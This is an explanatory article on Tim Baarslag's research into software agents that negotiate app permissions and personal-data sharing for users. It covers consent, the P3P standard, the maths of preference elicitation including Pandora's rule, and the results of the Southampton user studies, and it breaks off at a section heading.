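# Tim Baarslag on Personal Negotiation Agents: Privacy, Consent and Preference Elicitation

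## Why have software negotiate over personal data?

Tim Baarslag is a Dutch computer scientist who studies automated negotiation, in which software exchanges offers with another party on a person's behalf. He received his doctorate from Delft University of Technology in 2014 for a thesis called *What to Bid and When to Stop*. He then spent two years on a research fellowship in Southampton, at the city's university, studying how people could bargain over their personal data. In 2016 he moved to CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, where he now leads the Intelligent and Autonomous Systems group. Since June 2024 he has also been a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology. According to CWI's *Tim Baarslag appointed as professor Mathematics of Cooperative AI at TU Eindhoven*, he wants to develop a mathematical theory there of how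 several parties can make good decisions together. His website also lists an associate professorship at Utrecht University, but CWI's staff page, *Tim Baarslag*, does not.

Negotiation researchers have long studied what to bid and when to stop, but software can't decide either without knowing what its user wants. Baarslag wrote in the magazine *ERCIM News* that a key challenge is that users are often unwilling or unable to specify their preferences fully, so the software has to negotiate with little knowledge of what they want. Personal data is a hard case because few people could say what their contact list is worth to them.

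### The trouble with consent

Baarslag's fellowship was part of Meaningful Consent in the Digital Economy, a Southampton project led by the computer scientist m.c. schraefel. The project ran from March 2014 to August 2017 with £780,000 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The University of Southampton's *EPSRC Meaningful Consent in the Digital Economy* (2013) gave the example of a software update, where a person who clicks "accept" on the licence terms without reading them gives "meaningless" consent.

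Reading the terms is not a realistic remedy. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Lorrie Faith Cranor, 2012) cites an estimate by Cranor and Aleecia McDonald that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits, once a year each, would take 244 hours a year. A single page often also involves advertising networks and analytics firms that the visitor has never heard of. More information doesn't reliably change what people do, either. In her Southampton doctoral thesis, *Consent Mechanisms in Privacy Engineering*, Dorota Filipczuk (2021) told one group of participants how to stop the collection of data about their online activity. She told a second group the same thing, along with who collected the data and how. She found no significant difference between the two groups.

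Until late 2015, Android users had to accept every permission an app requested or go without the app. Some requests had little to do with what the app did; the game *Angry Birds*, a common example, required location data. The requests also came while people were installing the app and thinking about something else. They were becoming more numerous as homes and public places filled with connected devices that gather data. In the University of Southampton's *Southampton researchers lead radical new approach to personal data sharing* (2018), schraefel's team argued that the habit of clicking "accept" and pretending to have read the terms would not scale.

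The main question at a workshop the project held in February 2015 was still how to define meaningful consent, according to the blog post *Barbershop quartet* (2015). *Mechanisms for Meaningful Consent in Internet of Things* (Wakenshaw, Maple and colleagues, 2018), which schraefel co-wrote, later described it as consent that people can see, understand and control, with real choices open to them. This requires both understanding and real alternatives. A lawyer may understand every line of a policy but still have to take it or leave it, and a user may be offered thirty switches she cannot interpret. Negotiation mainly provides alternatives. It is less clear whether it also helps people understand their choices, especially when software does the negotiating.

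### An earlier attempt: P3P

The idea of using software to handle privacy terms is much older than the Southampton project. In May 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, launched the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website would describe its data practices in a fixed, machine-readable vocabulary of 17 categories of data and 12 purposes for using them, and the visitor's browser would compare this with her settings. Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, give the example of a shopper called Claudia, who has set her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. She browses a shop's catalogue without interruption because its policy there matches her settings. At the checkout, the browser warns her that the shop wants her number and explains why, and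 she decides whether to continue.

Cranor, who worked on the standard, recalls in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design* (2002) that many participants at first wanted browsers and websites to negotiate through a series of offers and counter-offers. The working groups cut this to a single round, in which the site had to present all its offers at the start, and then dropped negotiation altogether so that websites could use P3P without special software. Industry had also shown little interest in negotiation. Cranor and Paul Resnick had analysed such negotiations in theory and concluded that they would probably encourage websites to adopt strategies that did nothing for consumers' privacy.

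The remaining part of P3P, a format for notices, came out in 2002 and did not do well. Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies (small files that let outside firms recognise a visitor) that lacked a satisfactory P3P summary. That pushed advertising networks to adopt the standard, and about a third of the most popular websites also adopted it. *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (Carson, 2010) reported, from another of Cranor's studies, that many sites then found a way round the check. The standard also had no way to make sites follow the policies they declared. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never built P3P in, and when Cranor asked audiences at her talks, almost nobody outside privacy circles had heard of it. The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part, and W3C retired the last version in August 2018.

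In *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*, a 2017 paper on their own negotiating software, Baarslag, Alan and colleagues attribute P3P's poor uptake to lack of interest and use, and add that its purpose was to express preferences, not to negotiate. Their description of its purpose fits the published standard, but P3P's designers had originally wanted to include negotiation. They removed it partly because they doubted it would help consumers. Anyone who proposes negotiation again has to address that doubt as well as the problem of getting companies to take part.

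### How bargaining over data works

Suppose a map app costs £2, and its maker will give a discount in return for data. The three open *issues* are whether the user shares her location, whether she shares her contacts, and whether the discount is nothing, £1 or £2. A complete *offer* fixes a value for each issue, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible agreements. Real cases can have more issues. One example in the 2017 paper also covers the purpose of the sharing and the rules for retaining the data.

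The *utility* of an agreement is a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Baarslag and colleagues use the common additive form

v(ω) = w₁·e₁(ω₁) + w₂·e₂(ω₂) + … + wₘ·eₘ(ωₘ)

where ω is an agreement on m issues, eᵢ is the score of the value agreed on issue i, and the weight wᵢ is how much that issue matters to the user. The weights add up to 1. Let this user's weights be 0.5 for contacts, 0.4 for the discount and 0.1 for location. Keeping a type of data scores 1 and sharing it scores 0, while the three discounts score 0, 0.5 and 1. Her *reservation value*, the utility of ending with no agreement, is 0.55. The maker, for its part, can earn £1.50 from her location and £0.75 from her contacts.

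| Outcome | User's utility | Maker's income |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.55 | £0 |
| Full price, no data shared | 0.60 | £2.00 |
| Location and contacts shared, £2 off | 0.40 | £2.25 |
| Only location shared, £1 off | 0.70 | £2.50 |

If the maker insists on both kinds of data, the two sides can negotiate only the discount, and every pound the user gains is a pound the maker loses. Even the full £2 discount gives her a value of only 0.40, which is below her reservation value, so she walks away and the maker earns nothing. If the data is negotiable too, she can share her location, which she hardly minds giving up and the maker values most, and keep her contacts private. Both sides then do better than they would at full price.

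The gain exists only because the two sides care about different things. A user with a weight of 0.4 on location and 0.1 on the discount would get 0.90 by paying full price and sharing nothing, and no discount on the list would persuade her to share. Bargaining over several issues can produce a deal that suits both parties, but it does not guarantee one.

A *negotiation agent*, software that bargains for this user, has to work from beliefs about both sides. Its *user model* is what it believes about her preferences, here the weights and scores. Its *opponent model* is what it believes about how the maker will respond, such as how likely the maker is to give a £1 discount in return for location alone. Mistakes in the user model can lead to bad deals. An agent that swapped her weights for location and contacts might trade her contacts for £1 off because it believed the deal was worth 0.70 to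 her. The deal would actually be worth 0.30, well below what she gets by walking away. The agent can ask about her preferences first, but every question takes some of the attention that the agent is supposed to save her.

### The proposal for app permissions and the 2016 pilot

In *Negotiating Mobile App Permissions* (2015), Baarslag, Liccardi and colleagues proposed applying this to phones. User and app would settle each permission separately, and the terms could depend on context, since a person may be happy to share data while relaxing but not at work. An agent would negotiate for the user, because doing so by hand with every app would be cumbersome. The user would set the agent's policy well before buying anything and review it at scheduled times, much as people review bank statements. They expected developers to benefit too, by gaining customers who would otherwise have stayed away,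 and called this a win-win opportunity. They also suggested that app stores could act as hubs for the negotiations. The paper presented no data to support its argument, and it did not address Cranor and Resnick's worry about how websites would behave once they could bargain.

In *Negotiation as an Interaction Mechanism for Deciding App Permissions*, a first test without an agent, Baarslag, Marreiros and colleagues (2016) studied how people would respond to negotiating at all. They built an Android app that provided no service but paid people, in points convertible to cash, for sharing contacts, text messages, location, photos and browsing history from their own phones.

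The seven participants, three women and four men aged 18 to 25, were all Southampton students recruited through the researchers' personal contacts. Each made 12 decisions while thinking aloud. In six of them, the app set which data would be shared and how many points it offered, and the participant could only accept or decline. In the other six, participants chose which data to share and could request as many quotes as they liked by pressing a button, losing 10 points for each. Prices followed the same preset scenarios in both conditions, so participants were in effect negotiating with a price list. After accepting, they saw the items the app had picked at random, such as a particular photo, and could withdraw any of them. The researchers had told participants that whatever they shared would appear on a public website, and revealed only at the end that none of it had.

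All seven said they preferred negotiating, mostly because they could adjust the permissions and felt more in control. They asked for between 4 and 11 quotes each and earned around £8 out of a possible £10. They were most reluctant to share their contacts, because many felt they had no right to sell other people's details, though some had fewer qualms about people they hardly knew or disliked. Most were not very worried about sharing text messages, which they thought would mean nothing out of context.

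After some practice, most participants in the pilot settled on a fixed set of data they were willing to share and kept to it almost regardless of the price. One shared everything except contacts, took a single quote and accepted it at once. Participants seemed to have little sense of what their data was worth, and some judged an offer by what the same data had fetched earlier in the session. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on people trading privacy for money. It suggests that participants liked being free to choose permissions one by one, which does not require bargaining. The pilot cannot separate the effect of choice from that of bargaining, because the take-it-or-leave-it condition offered neither.

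Baarslag and colleagues present the results as preliminary. The study had only seven participants, all acquaintances of the university's researchers. The abstract mentions higher user satisfaction, but the evidence is which version participants said they preferred. The researchers also saw that the review screen had distorted participants' choices. Participants worked out that a sensitive photo was unlikely to come up and that they could withdraw it if it did, so they could be generous at first. For later work, the researchers proposed letting people record regret instead of taking data back. They also expected that a take-it-or-leave-it approach might have advantages when people are short of time or busy with something else, as most people are when they meet permission requests outside a laboratory.

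Phones now offer some of what the participants liked. Android has let users grant or refuse sensitive permissions one at a time since version 6.0 in 2015, and as of 2026 both Android and Apple's iOS also let them grant access to location for a single use or share only an approximate position. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires that where a company relies on consent, it must be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Machine-readable preferences are also returning, in a simpler form than P3P. A law that California passed in 2025 requires web browsers to offer, from January 2027, a setting that tells sites not to sell or share the user's data. These measures all let people refuse more precisely than they could in 2014, but none lets them make a counter-offer.

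## When is it worth asking the user another question?

Researchers who study *preference elicitation* (finding out what a user wants) account for the attention a question takes by subtracting a *bother cost* from the user's utility each time the agent asks one. For example, a user who gets a deal worth 0.8 after two questions, each with a bother cost of 0.05, ends up with a utility of 0.7. A question is worth asking only if the agent expects the answer to improve the result by more than the bother cost.

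### Pandora's rule

In 2015, Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, proposed a way to make this choice while the negotiation is under way. Their agent starts with a rough idea of how much the user would like each possible offer, such as "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6", and an estimate p of the chance that the other party would accept it. By paying the bother cost, it learns the exact utility of one offer. It can then ask about another, send or accept an offer, or break off. Sending an offer of known utility U is worth

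v = p·U + (1 − p)·α

where α is the *aspiration value*, the utility the agent expects from the rest of the negotiation if the other party refuses.

The value of a question also depends on the questions that may follow it, which makes the choice hard. Baarslag and Gerding recognised this as Pandora's problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A searcher faces closed boxes with prizes of unknown value, pays to open them one at a time, and finally keeps a single prize. Here the boxes are offers, and opening one means asking the user about it. Weitzman gave each box an index z, the number that solves

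expected value of max(v − z, 0) = c

where c is the cost of opening the box. The left side is the average amount by which the offer beats z, counting zero whenever it falls short. The index is therefore how good a sure alternative has to be before the question stops being worth its cost. *Pandora's rule* is to ask about the offer with the highest index, provided that this index exceeds the best value already in hand, and otherwise to stop.

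Choosing the question with the largest expected gain by itself can go wrong. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give the example of a searcher who already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. One holds 14 or nothing, with equal chances. The other holds 18 with a chance of one in five, and otherwise nothing. If she could open only one, the 14 box would gain her 1 on average and the 18 box only 0.6. But starting with the 18 box gives her an average of 11.4, against 11.3 if she starts with the 14 box, because she can still try the 14 box if the 18 box is empty. The indices, 13 for the 18 box and 12 for the 14 box, give the right order. The loss from choosing the wrong order is small here, but in other cases it can be arbitrarily large.

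In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice in a negotiation that is about to end. Each question the agent asks her takes 0.2 off the value of the outcome, and going without the software is worth 0.2. The supplier has proposed two deals, one risky and one safe, and the agent could propose a more ambitious one.

| Offer | Alice's utility | Chance the supplier agrees | Index |
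|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | certain | 0.37 |
| Ambitious | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | certain | 0.30 |

The risky offer's index is about 0.37, the value of z at which the average excess over z, (1 − z)²/2, equals the question's cost of 0.2. The safe offer is worth 0.5 on average, so its index is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. Sending the ambitious offer is worth between 0.5 and 0.55 once the agent allows for a refusal, so its index is 0.525 − 0.2 = 0.325. The risky offer has the same average as the safe one, but the agent asks about it first because Alice might love it. If its utility is above 0.325, the agent accepts it. If not, the agent asks about the ambitious offer and sends it whatever she answers.

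### The cost of always asking first

That second question is odd because it costs Alice 0.2 and the answer cannot change what the agent does. The agent must ask it anyway, because the model lets it send or accept only offers it has asked about. Baarslag and Gerding impose this rule because an unknown offer might turn out worse than no agreement, but in this example only the risky offer could. The rule also does not protect Alice from the cost of the questions. If she dislikes the risky offer and the supplier refuses the ambitious one, she ends up with 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

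Baarslag and Gerding's policy is optimal only among strategies that always ask first. An agent that could act on its best guess would not ask Alice anything. They do not calculate what the policy is worth to her, but from their numbers it works out to about 0.35 after subtracting the utility lost by asking questions. The risky offer has a 0.675 chance of being good enough to accept, and is then worth 0.66 on average before that subtraction. Otherwise the agent asks a second question and sends the ambitious offer, which is worth 0.325 after subtracting the second question but not the first. Without any questions, accepting the safe offer is worth 0.5 on average and at least 0.4, and sending the ambitious offer is worth 0.525. Knowing all three utilities exactly would raise that 0.525 only to about 0.65, a gain smaller than the utility lost by asking one question.

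The same restriction applied in the simulations. Baarslag and Gerding generated 200 negotiation scenarios with 10 possible outcomes each, ran each of them 10 times, and varied the cost of a question from 0 to 1. They compared Pandora's rule with four other strategies:

- asking about a random offer in every round
- asking about every offer
- asking about the offers with the highest expected value after costs
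- doing the same, but also asking about every offer that came in

Pandora's rule earned more than all four at costs between 0.1 and 0.7, and when questions cost nothing it did as well as asking about everything. Above a cost of about 0.65, its best option was to ask nothing, break off the negotiation and take the reservation value of 0.25. But an average offer in these scenarios was, by design, worth 0.5 to the user, so accepting one without asking anything would often have been better, and none of the strategies could do this. The simulations show that Pandora's rule chooses questions well, but they don't show that asking is better than making a sensible guess.

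Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied a searcher who may take a box without opening it. This saves the cost of inspection, but the box may be worth less than she expected. Weitzman's simple ranking no longer always works, because what she finds in one box can change the order in which she should open the others. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. They also gave a method that can get as close to the best result as desired, though getting closer takes more computation.

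Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, showed that a searcher can always get at least half of the best possible result by using the better of two much simpler policies: following Pandora's rule, or taking the most promising box unopened. This works because the best policy earns its total partly from opened boxes, where Pandora's rule does at least as well, and partly from closed ones, where taking the most promising box does at least as well. Deciding in advance which box, if any, to leave closed raises the guarantee to about 63%. In a laboratory experiment, people earned less when they could choose only among options they had inspected (Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris, *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*).

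### Asking only when the answer could change the plan

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, dropped the requirement that the agent ask the user about an offer before sending it. The agent can decide to send an offer based on the offer's average utility, and its questions no longer have to produce an exact number. For example, it can ask, "Is this worth more than 0.75 to you?"

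The agent plans a sequence of offers to make until the other party accepts one or time runs out. Ending with no deal counts as zero in this model. Offering y first and then x is worth

p(y)·u(y) + (1 − p(y))·p(x)·u(x)

where p is the chance of acceptance and u the average utility, given what the agent believes about its user. Baarslag and Kaisers call this the *expected expected utility*, because it averages over both the other party's possible responses and the user's possible preferences. The *value of information* of a question is the amount by which the answer improves the best plan, averaged over the possible answers.

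Baarslag and Kaisers give the example of a home energy system that negotiates with a neighbour. Deal x offers part of the household's battery capacity now, and deal y supplies energy 15 minutes later. They leave several of the numbers open. Suppose x is worth 0.7 to the user, and y is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The neighbour has a 0.8 chance of accepting x and a 0.5 chance of accepting y, and the agent has time to offer both. The agent can ask the user whether y is worth more than 0.75.

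| User's answer | Average utility of y | Best plan | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 0.75 | y, then x | 0.655 |
| Yes | 0.875 | y, then x | 0.7175 |
| No | 0.625 | x, then y | 0.6225 |

The two answers are equally likely, so the agent can expect 0.67 after asking. The question is worth 0.67 − 0.655 = 0.015, and the agent should ask it only if the bother cost is lower than that. The whole gain comes from the "no" answer, which makes the agent offer x first. If x were worth 0.6, y would still be the better first offer after either answer, and the question would be worth nothing. The question would also be worth nothing if there were time for only one offer, because the neighbour is so much more likely to accept x that the agent would offer it whatever the answer.

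With many possible offers, checking every sequence would take too long. Baarslag and Kaisers proved that a greedy method, which adds one offer at a time, still finds the best plan. The agent starts with the offer that is worth most by itself, then keeps adding whichever offer improves the plan most until it reaches the number the deadline allows. It then sorts the offers, putting those the user would like best first. In the energy example, it picks x (0.56 against 0.375 for y), adds y, and then moves y to the front. To choose a question, the agent makes such a plan for every possible answer to every question on its list, averages the plans' values for each question and subtracts the cost of asking. If the highest result exceeds the value of the current plan, the agent asks that question, updates its beliefs and starts again. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can miss a question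 that is worth asking only in combination with another.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the method on three scenarios from a 2012 negotiation competition, with a deadline of 10 offers and 258 possible questions. It did better than the other strategies at every question cost, and significantly better than asking nothing when a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. It also beat agents that chose questions to halve their uncertainty about the user, presumably because much of what those agents learned was irrelevant to the deals they could get. The agents started with no information about the user's preferences, which makes questions look more valuable than they would be to an agent that had already negotiated for the same person.

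Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, compared the two approaches on ten competition scenarios. Value-of-information methods did better than Pandora's rule, although the difference was not significant when asking carried almost no penalty. Their own version also calculates the best cut-off to ask about, so nobody has to list questions beforehand. In a second experiment with random scenarios, all the methods except random questioning performed about equally well when there were only 10 outcomes. The value-of-information methods were also more than a thousand times slower at choosing questions, so Pandora's rule remains attractive when speed matters. Baarslag's permission agent uses it to decide which quotes to request.

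### Easier questions, and a competition

In both models, the user judges whole offers, and Pandora's rule assumes that an answer about one offer gives no information about the others. That assumption is unrealistic for personal data. A user who hates one deal because it includes her contacts will probably dislike other deals that include them. People also find it hard to put a number on an outcome, but most can say which of two they prefer.

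Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag addressed both problems in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (2019). Their agent asks the user to compare two outcomes, and she can also say that she has no preference. The agent uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar outcomes tend to have similar utilities, so each answer also updates its estimates for related outcomes. In a simulation with 10 options, where this kind of agent could score at most 8, it scored 7.66 with about 10 questions when there was no penalty for asking. When each question reduced the final result by 3%, it asked fewer than two on average and still scored 6.54. An agent that asked random questions scored 4.80 and 3.97 respectively, but it is a weak baseline because it ignored the penalty when deciding when to stop, and asked only about four questions even when there was no penalty.

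The agent can also ask questions before the negotiation begins. In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij planned a sequence of comparisons that each halve the range of possible issue weights. The agent needs to know only the user's best and worst outcomes. In the map app example, it could first offer her a choice between keeping her location private at full price and sharing it for £2 off, with her contacts shared either way. She would take the discount, which has a weight of 0.4 against 0.1 for location. The agent then adds privacy for her contacts, the remaining issue, to the option she rejected, and asks whether she would rather keep both kinds of data private at full price or share both for £2 off. She would choose privacy, and these two answers rule out three quarters of the possible weights.

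Magra and colleagues did not test whether this leads to better deals. The 2017 experiments give some reason to doubt it, because the agents that tried to halve their uncertainty did worse than the one that considered how each answer would affect the negotiation. But the agents in those experiments asked about the utility of single outcomes, not the weights behind them, so the results may not apply here.

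The 2020 negotiation league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between negotiation programs, gave each agent a partial ranking of its user's preferences. An agent could ask the user to add another outcome to the ranking, but each question carried a penalty. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021) report the scores of the five finalists, including their own, AgentKT, in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*.

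| Agent | Utility before question costs | Question costs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT got the best deals but came fourth because it asked a fixed number of questions, regardless of how much information it already had. Its elicitation cost was more than four times the winner's. Two finalists had no elicitation cost, and one of them came second. Ninagawa and colleagues concluded that the initial rankings probably contained enough information, though they do not expect this to be true in general. The agents also bargained differently, so the table cannot show how much the questions contributed.

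### What a question costs a real person

All of these negotiation tests used simulated users who answered truthfully. Leahu and colleagues' model allows for unreliable answers, but the answers in their simulation always followed the user's true preferences. Real people are less consistent. The participants in the 2016 pilot who compared offers with earlier prices might have answered an agent differently later in the session. In the 2015 model, a single answer settles the utility of an offer for good, so an agent would have no reason to ask again after a careless answer.

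The bother costs were also assumptions. Baarslag and Gerding suggested that the cost could depend on how patient a user is and how often the agent has recently interrupted her, and Baarslag and Kaisers left finding a suitable cost function to future work. In Leahu and colleagues' simulation, raising the cost from zero to 3% per question cut the number of questions from ten to fewer than two, so a designer who sets it badly will produce an agent that either asks too often or guesses when it should ask.

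Bother is also hard to measure on the same scale as the deal. For the map app user, a utility of 0.1 is worth 50p off the price, so a question worth 0.015 is worth 7.5p to her. A bother cost of 0.2, as in Alice's example, would be £1 per question for an app that costs £2. If she were negotiating over a house, where far more money separates the best outcome from the worst, the same interruption would have a bother cost close to zero. A bother cost measured in one kind of negotiation therefore cannot simply be reused in another.

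## How does the permission agent bargain, and how well did it serve its users?

The permission agent that Baarslag built with colleagues bargains without first questioning its user. It asks the service for prices, shows the user the best deal it found, and learns from what she does with it. The agent still uses Pandora's rule to decide when to stop asking, but the cost in the rule is now the cost of asking the service a question.

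### Partial offers and quotes

In most automated negotiation, the two sides exchange complete offers until one accepts. Baarslag and colleagues considered this a poor fit for personal data, because people struggle to put a value on their privacy but can compare finished deals. Their 2017 agent therefore sends a *partial offer*, which specifies only what the user would share, such as her contacts and list of installed apps. The service replies with a *quote* that fills in the rest, such as a reward of 30 points. People often buy insurance this way, describing the cover they want and letting the insurer name the premium.

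The agent can accept the quote, send a different partial offer or end the negotiation. Earlier quotes stay open, so it can still accept the first one after receiving the third. Each quote reduces the value of the final deal by a fixed amount. Without this deduction, the agent could request a quote for every combination of data, and the service would have to reveal all its prices.

In this protocol, only the service sets the reward, so the two sides cannot haggle over money alone. An agent offered 30 points cannot ask for 40 for the same data. It can only change what it offers to share and see what reward the service quotes for that. A service that dislikes a combination can quote a reward so low that nobody would accept it.

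### How choices become weights

The agent values a deal as the reward minus a weight for each type of data shared:

v = r − (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ)

Here r is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and x is 1 for data the user shares and 0 for data she keeps. Each weight is the smallest reward the user would accept for sharing that type of data. If 100 points count as 1 and contacts have a weight of 0.10, she wants at least 10 points for her contacts.

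The agent infers these prices from the user's choices. Suppose she turns down 28 points for her contacts and messages, and accepts 15 points for her contacts alone. She presumably likes the deal she accepted at least as much as the one she rejected:

0.15 − w(contacts) ≥ 0.28 − w(contacts) − w(messages)

The weight for contacts cancels out, which leaves w(messages) ≥ 0.13. Every choice between two offers gives such an inequality. Sharing nothing also counts as an offer, so a user who accepts 10 points for her messages alone shows that w(messages) ≤ 0.10.

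If the same user makes both choices, no weight can satisfy both inequalities. Baarslag and colleagues found that such conflicts were common, so ordinary methods for solving a set of inequalities did not work. Their agent instead uses least squares. It squares the amount by which a set of weights misses each inequality, then chooses the weights with the smallest total. In this example the result is 0.115, which misses each inequality by 0.015. If two choices implied at least 0.13 and one implied at most 0.10, the result would be 0.12. Squaring gives large misses extra influence, so one careless choice at an extreme price can shift a weight more than several small inconsistencies.

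### Learning from the user, or from people like her

A new user has made no choices yet, so the agent has to rely on data from other people. The 2017 agent did this by sorting users into three *privacy types* devised by the privacy scholar Alan Westin: fundamentalists (who protect their data most), pragmatists, and the unconcerned. Westin's survey assigns each person a type based on three general questions, such as whether consumers have lost all control over how companies use their information.

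The survey was a poor predictor of what participants shared, an example of the gap between stated attitudes and behaviour that researchers call the *privacy paradox*. It also put 79% of participants in the same type, so it could not distinguish between most of them. The agent therefore used it only in the first round. After that, it sorted people by the proportion of possible disclosures they had made without regretting them. Those below 33% counted as fundamentalists, those from 33% to 66% as pragmatists, and those above 66% as unconcerned. For example, a user who made 5 of 15 possible disclosures and regretted two of them would score 20% and count as a fundamentalist. Each type had its own weights, which the researchers had calculated beforehand from the choices of 33 people who negotiated without an agent.

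More specific questions matched behaviour better than Westin's. Participants rated how sensitive they were about each type of data, and their ratings for messages and photos correlated strongly with how often they shared that data (between −0.72 and −0.78). The correlation was weaker for app lists and browsing history. But participants gave these ratings after the eight rounds, so they may partly have been describing what they had just done.

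Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, added an agent that learns from the individual user. It starts every user with the same weights, based on other people's choices, and recalculates them after each round. If a user's choice conflicts with an inequality based on someone else's choice, hers replaces it. This agent can learn that a particular user cares about keeping her photos private but not her messages, whereas the type-based agent can only switch her between three preset sets of weights. Its drawback is that it has to estimate five weights from a handful of decisions.

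### One round of bargaining

In the experiments, the service was a simple program that quoted a random number between (N − 1)·M/5 and N·M/5 for N types of data and a maximum reward of M points. The agent had these ranges but not the exact quotes, and 10 points were deducted for each quote. For example, a round might have a maximum reward of 100 points and a user with weights of 0.10 for contacts, 0.05 for apps, 0.05 for browsing history, 0.30 for messages and 0.40 for photos.

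| Data shared | Possible quote | Sum of weights | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 0–20 points | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Apps, browsing history | 20–40 points | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Apps, browsing history, contacts | 40–60 points | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus messages | 60–80 points | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All five | 80–100 points | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Sharing apps, browsing history and contacts brings in 0.50 on average. Subtracting 0.20 for the data and 0.10 for the quote gives an index of 0.20. The agent requests this quote because its index is the highest of all 32 combinations and is above zero, the value of sharing nothing. If the service offers 47 points, the deal is worth 0.27, which is higher than every other index, so the agent stops. After subtracting the 0.10 for the quote, the user gains 0.17.

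The agent would have stopped whatever the service had offered. Even the lowest possible quote, 40 points, makes the deal worth 0.20, and no other combination has an index above that. The same holds in every round. The range of possible quotes is never more than 20 points wide, so a quote can fall at most 10 points below its average, which is no more than the cost of asking again. Given the reward ranges and quote cost in the two papers, the agent should therefore never need a second quote, though neither paper mentions this. It only has to pick the combination with the best average result and check that this is worth 10 points. The experiments therefore tested the agent's user model much more than its search strategy.

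### The two studies

For the 2017 study, Baarslag and colleagues recruited 66 students at the University of Southampton, who installed an Android app on their own phones. In each of eight rounds, the app showed a proposed setting for the five types of data and a reward. Participants could accept it, or change the setting and spend 10 points on a new quote. As in the 2016 pilot, they believed that whatever they shared would appear on a public website. After each round, the app showed them three items from each type of data they had shared and asked whether they were happy to have shared it or regretted it, though they could not take anything back.

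Half of the participants saw proposed settings that the type-based agent had negotiated, and the others saw random ones. None of them knew there was an agent, so trust in it could not have led them to keep its settings.

The 2022 paper compares four groups of 33 students. One had a take-it-or-leave-it choice, one negotiated by hand from random settings, one used the individual agent and one used the type-based agent. Of the 132 participants, 66 come from the 2017 data, so the study is not an independent replication. Filipczuk writes in her thesis that the type-based agent's results are from 2017 and that she recruited the by-hand and individual-agent groups for the new study. This leaves the origin of the take-it-or-leave-it group unclear, because the 2017 paper describes no such group.

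| Group | Settings participants kept | Average effort (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it | not applicable | 4.19 |
| By hand, random settings | 60.76% | 5.33 |
| Individual agent | 58.86% | 5.88 |
| Type-based agent | 65.23% | 3.55 |

### How well the agents predicted choices

Both papers measure accuracy as the proportion of the five settings that a participant left unchanged. Participants changed an average of 1.74 of the type-based agent's settings per round, compared with 1.96 of the random ones, so the agent was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate. The difference after the first round was statistically significant (p = 0.013, in a one-sided test for improvement). Participants with the agent also rated the settings as more appropriate, with a median of 5 against 2. But none of the 11 people the researchers interviewed had noticed the settings improving.

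Random settings should match people's wishes about half the time. Participants kept 61% of them, which suggests that the proposal itself influenced their choices. One participant thought a ticked box for photos meant that photos were worth more. Others said they had forgotten to change a setting before accepting, which the accuracy score counts as a correct prediction.

The agent's score was only about four percentage points higher than it would have been if the agent had proposed sharing nothing every time. Participants in the 2017 study shared 3,090 items, and the app took three for each type of data shared, so they made about 1,030 of 2,640 possible disclosures, or 39%. Proposing to share nothing would therefore have matched about 61% of the final settings, even if the proposal had influenced nobody. This figure is approximate, partly because some phones had no browsing history to take.

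The individual agent did slightly worse than random settings overall. Filipczuk and colleagues point to its rising accuracy and suggest that it could eventually overtake the type-based agent. They cite its lead in the seventh round, but they also write that the type-based agent was the most accurate in every round after the first. A lead in one round out of eight, with 33 people in each group, is weak support. Their proposal to start with types and switch to the individual's own choices later is still sensible, and more recent work on a related problem supports it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict which permissions people would grant to AI agents acting for them. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of the user's past decisions, and giving it one to four of them raised its accuracy by 10.8%.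 Its overall accuracy was 85.1%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the Southampton agents, but a few personal examples evidently help when the model already has a good starting point.

### More sharing, and more regrets

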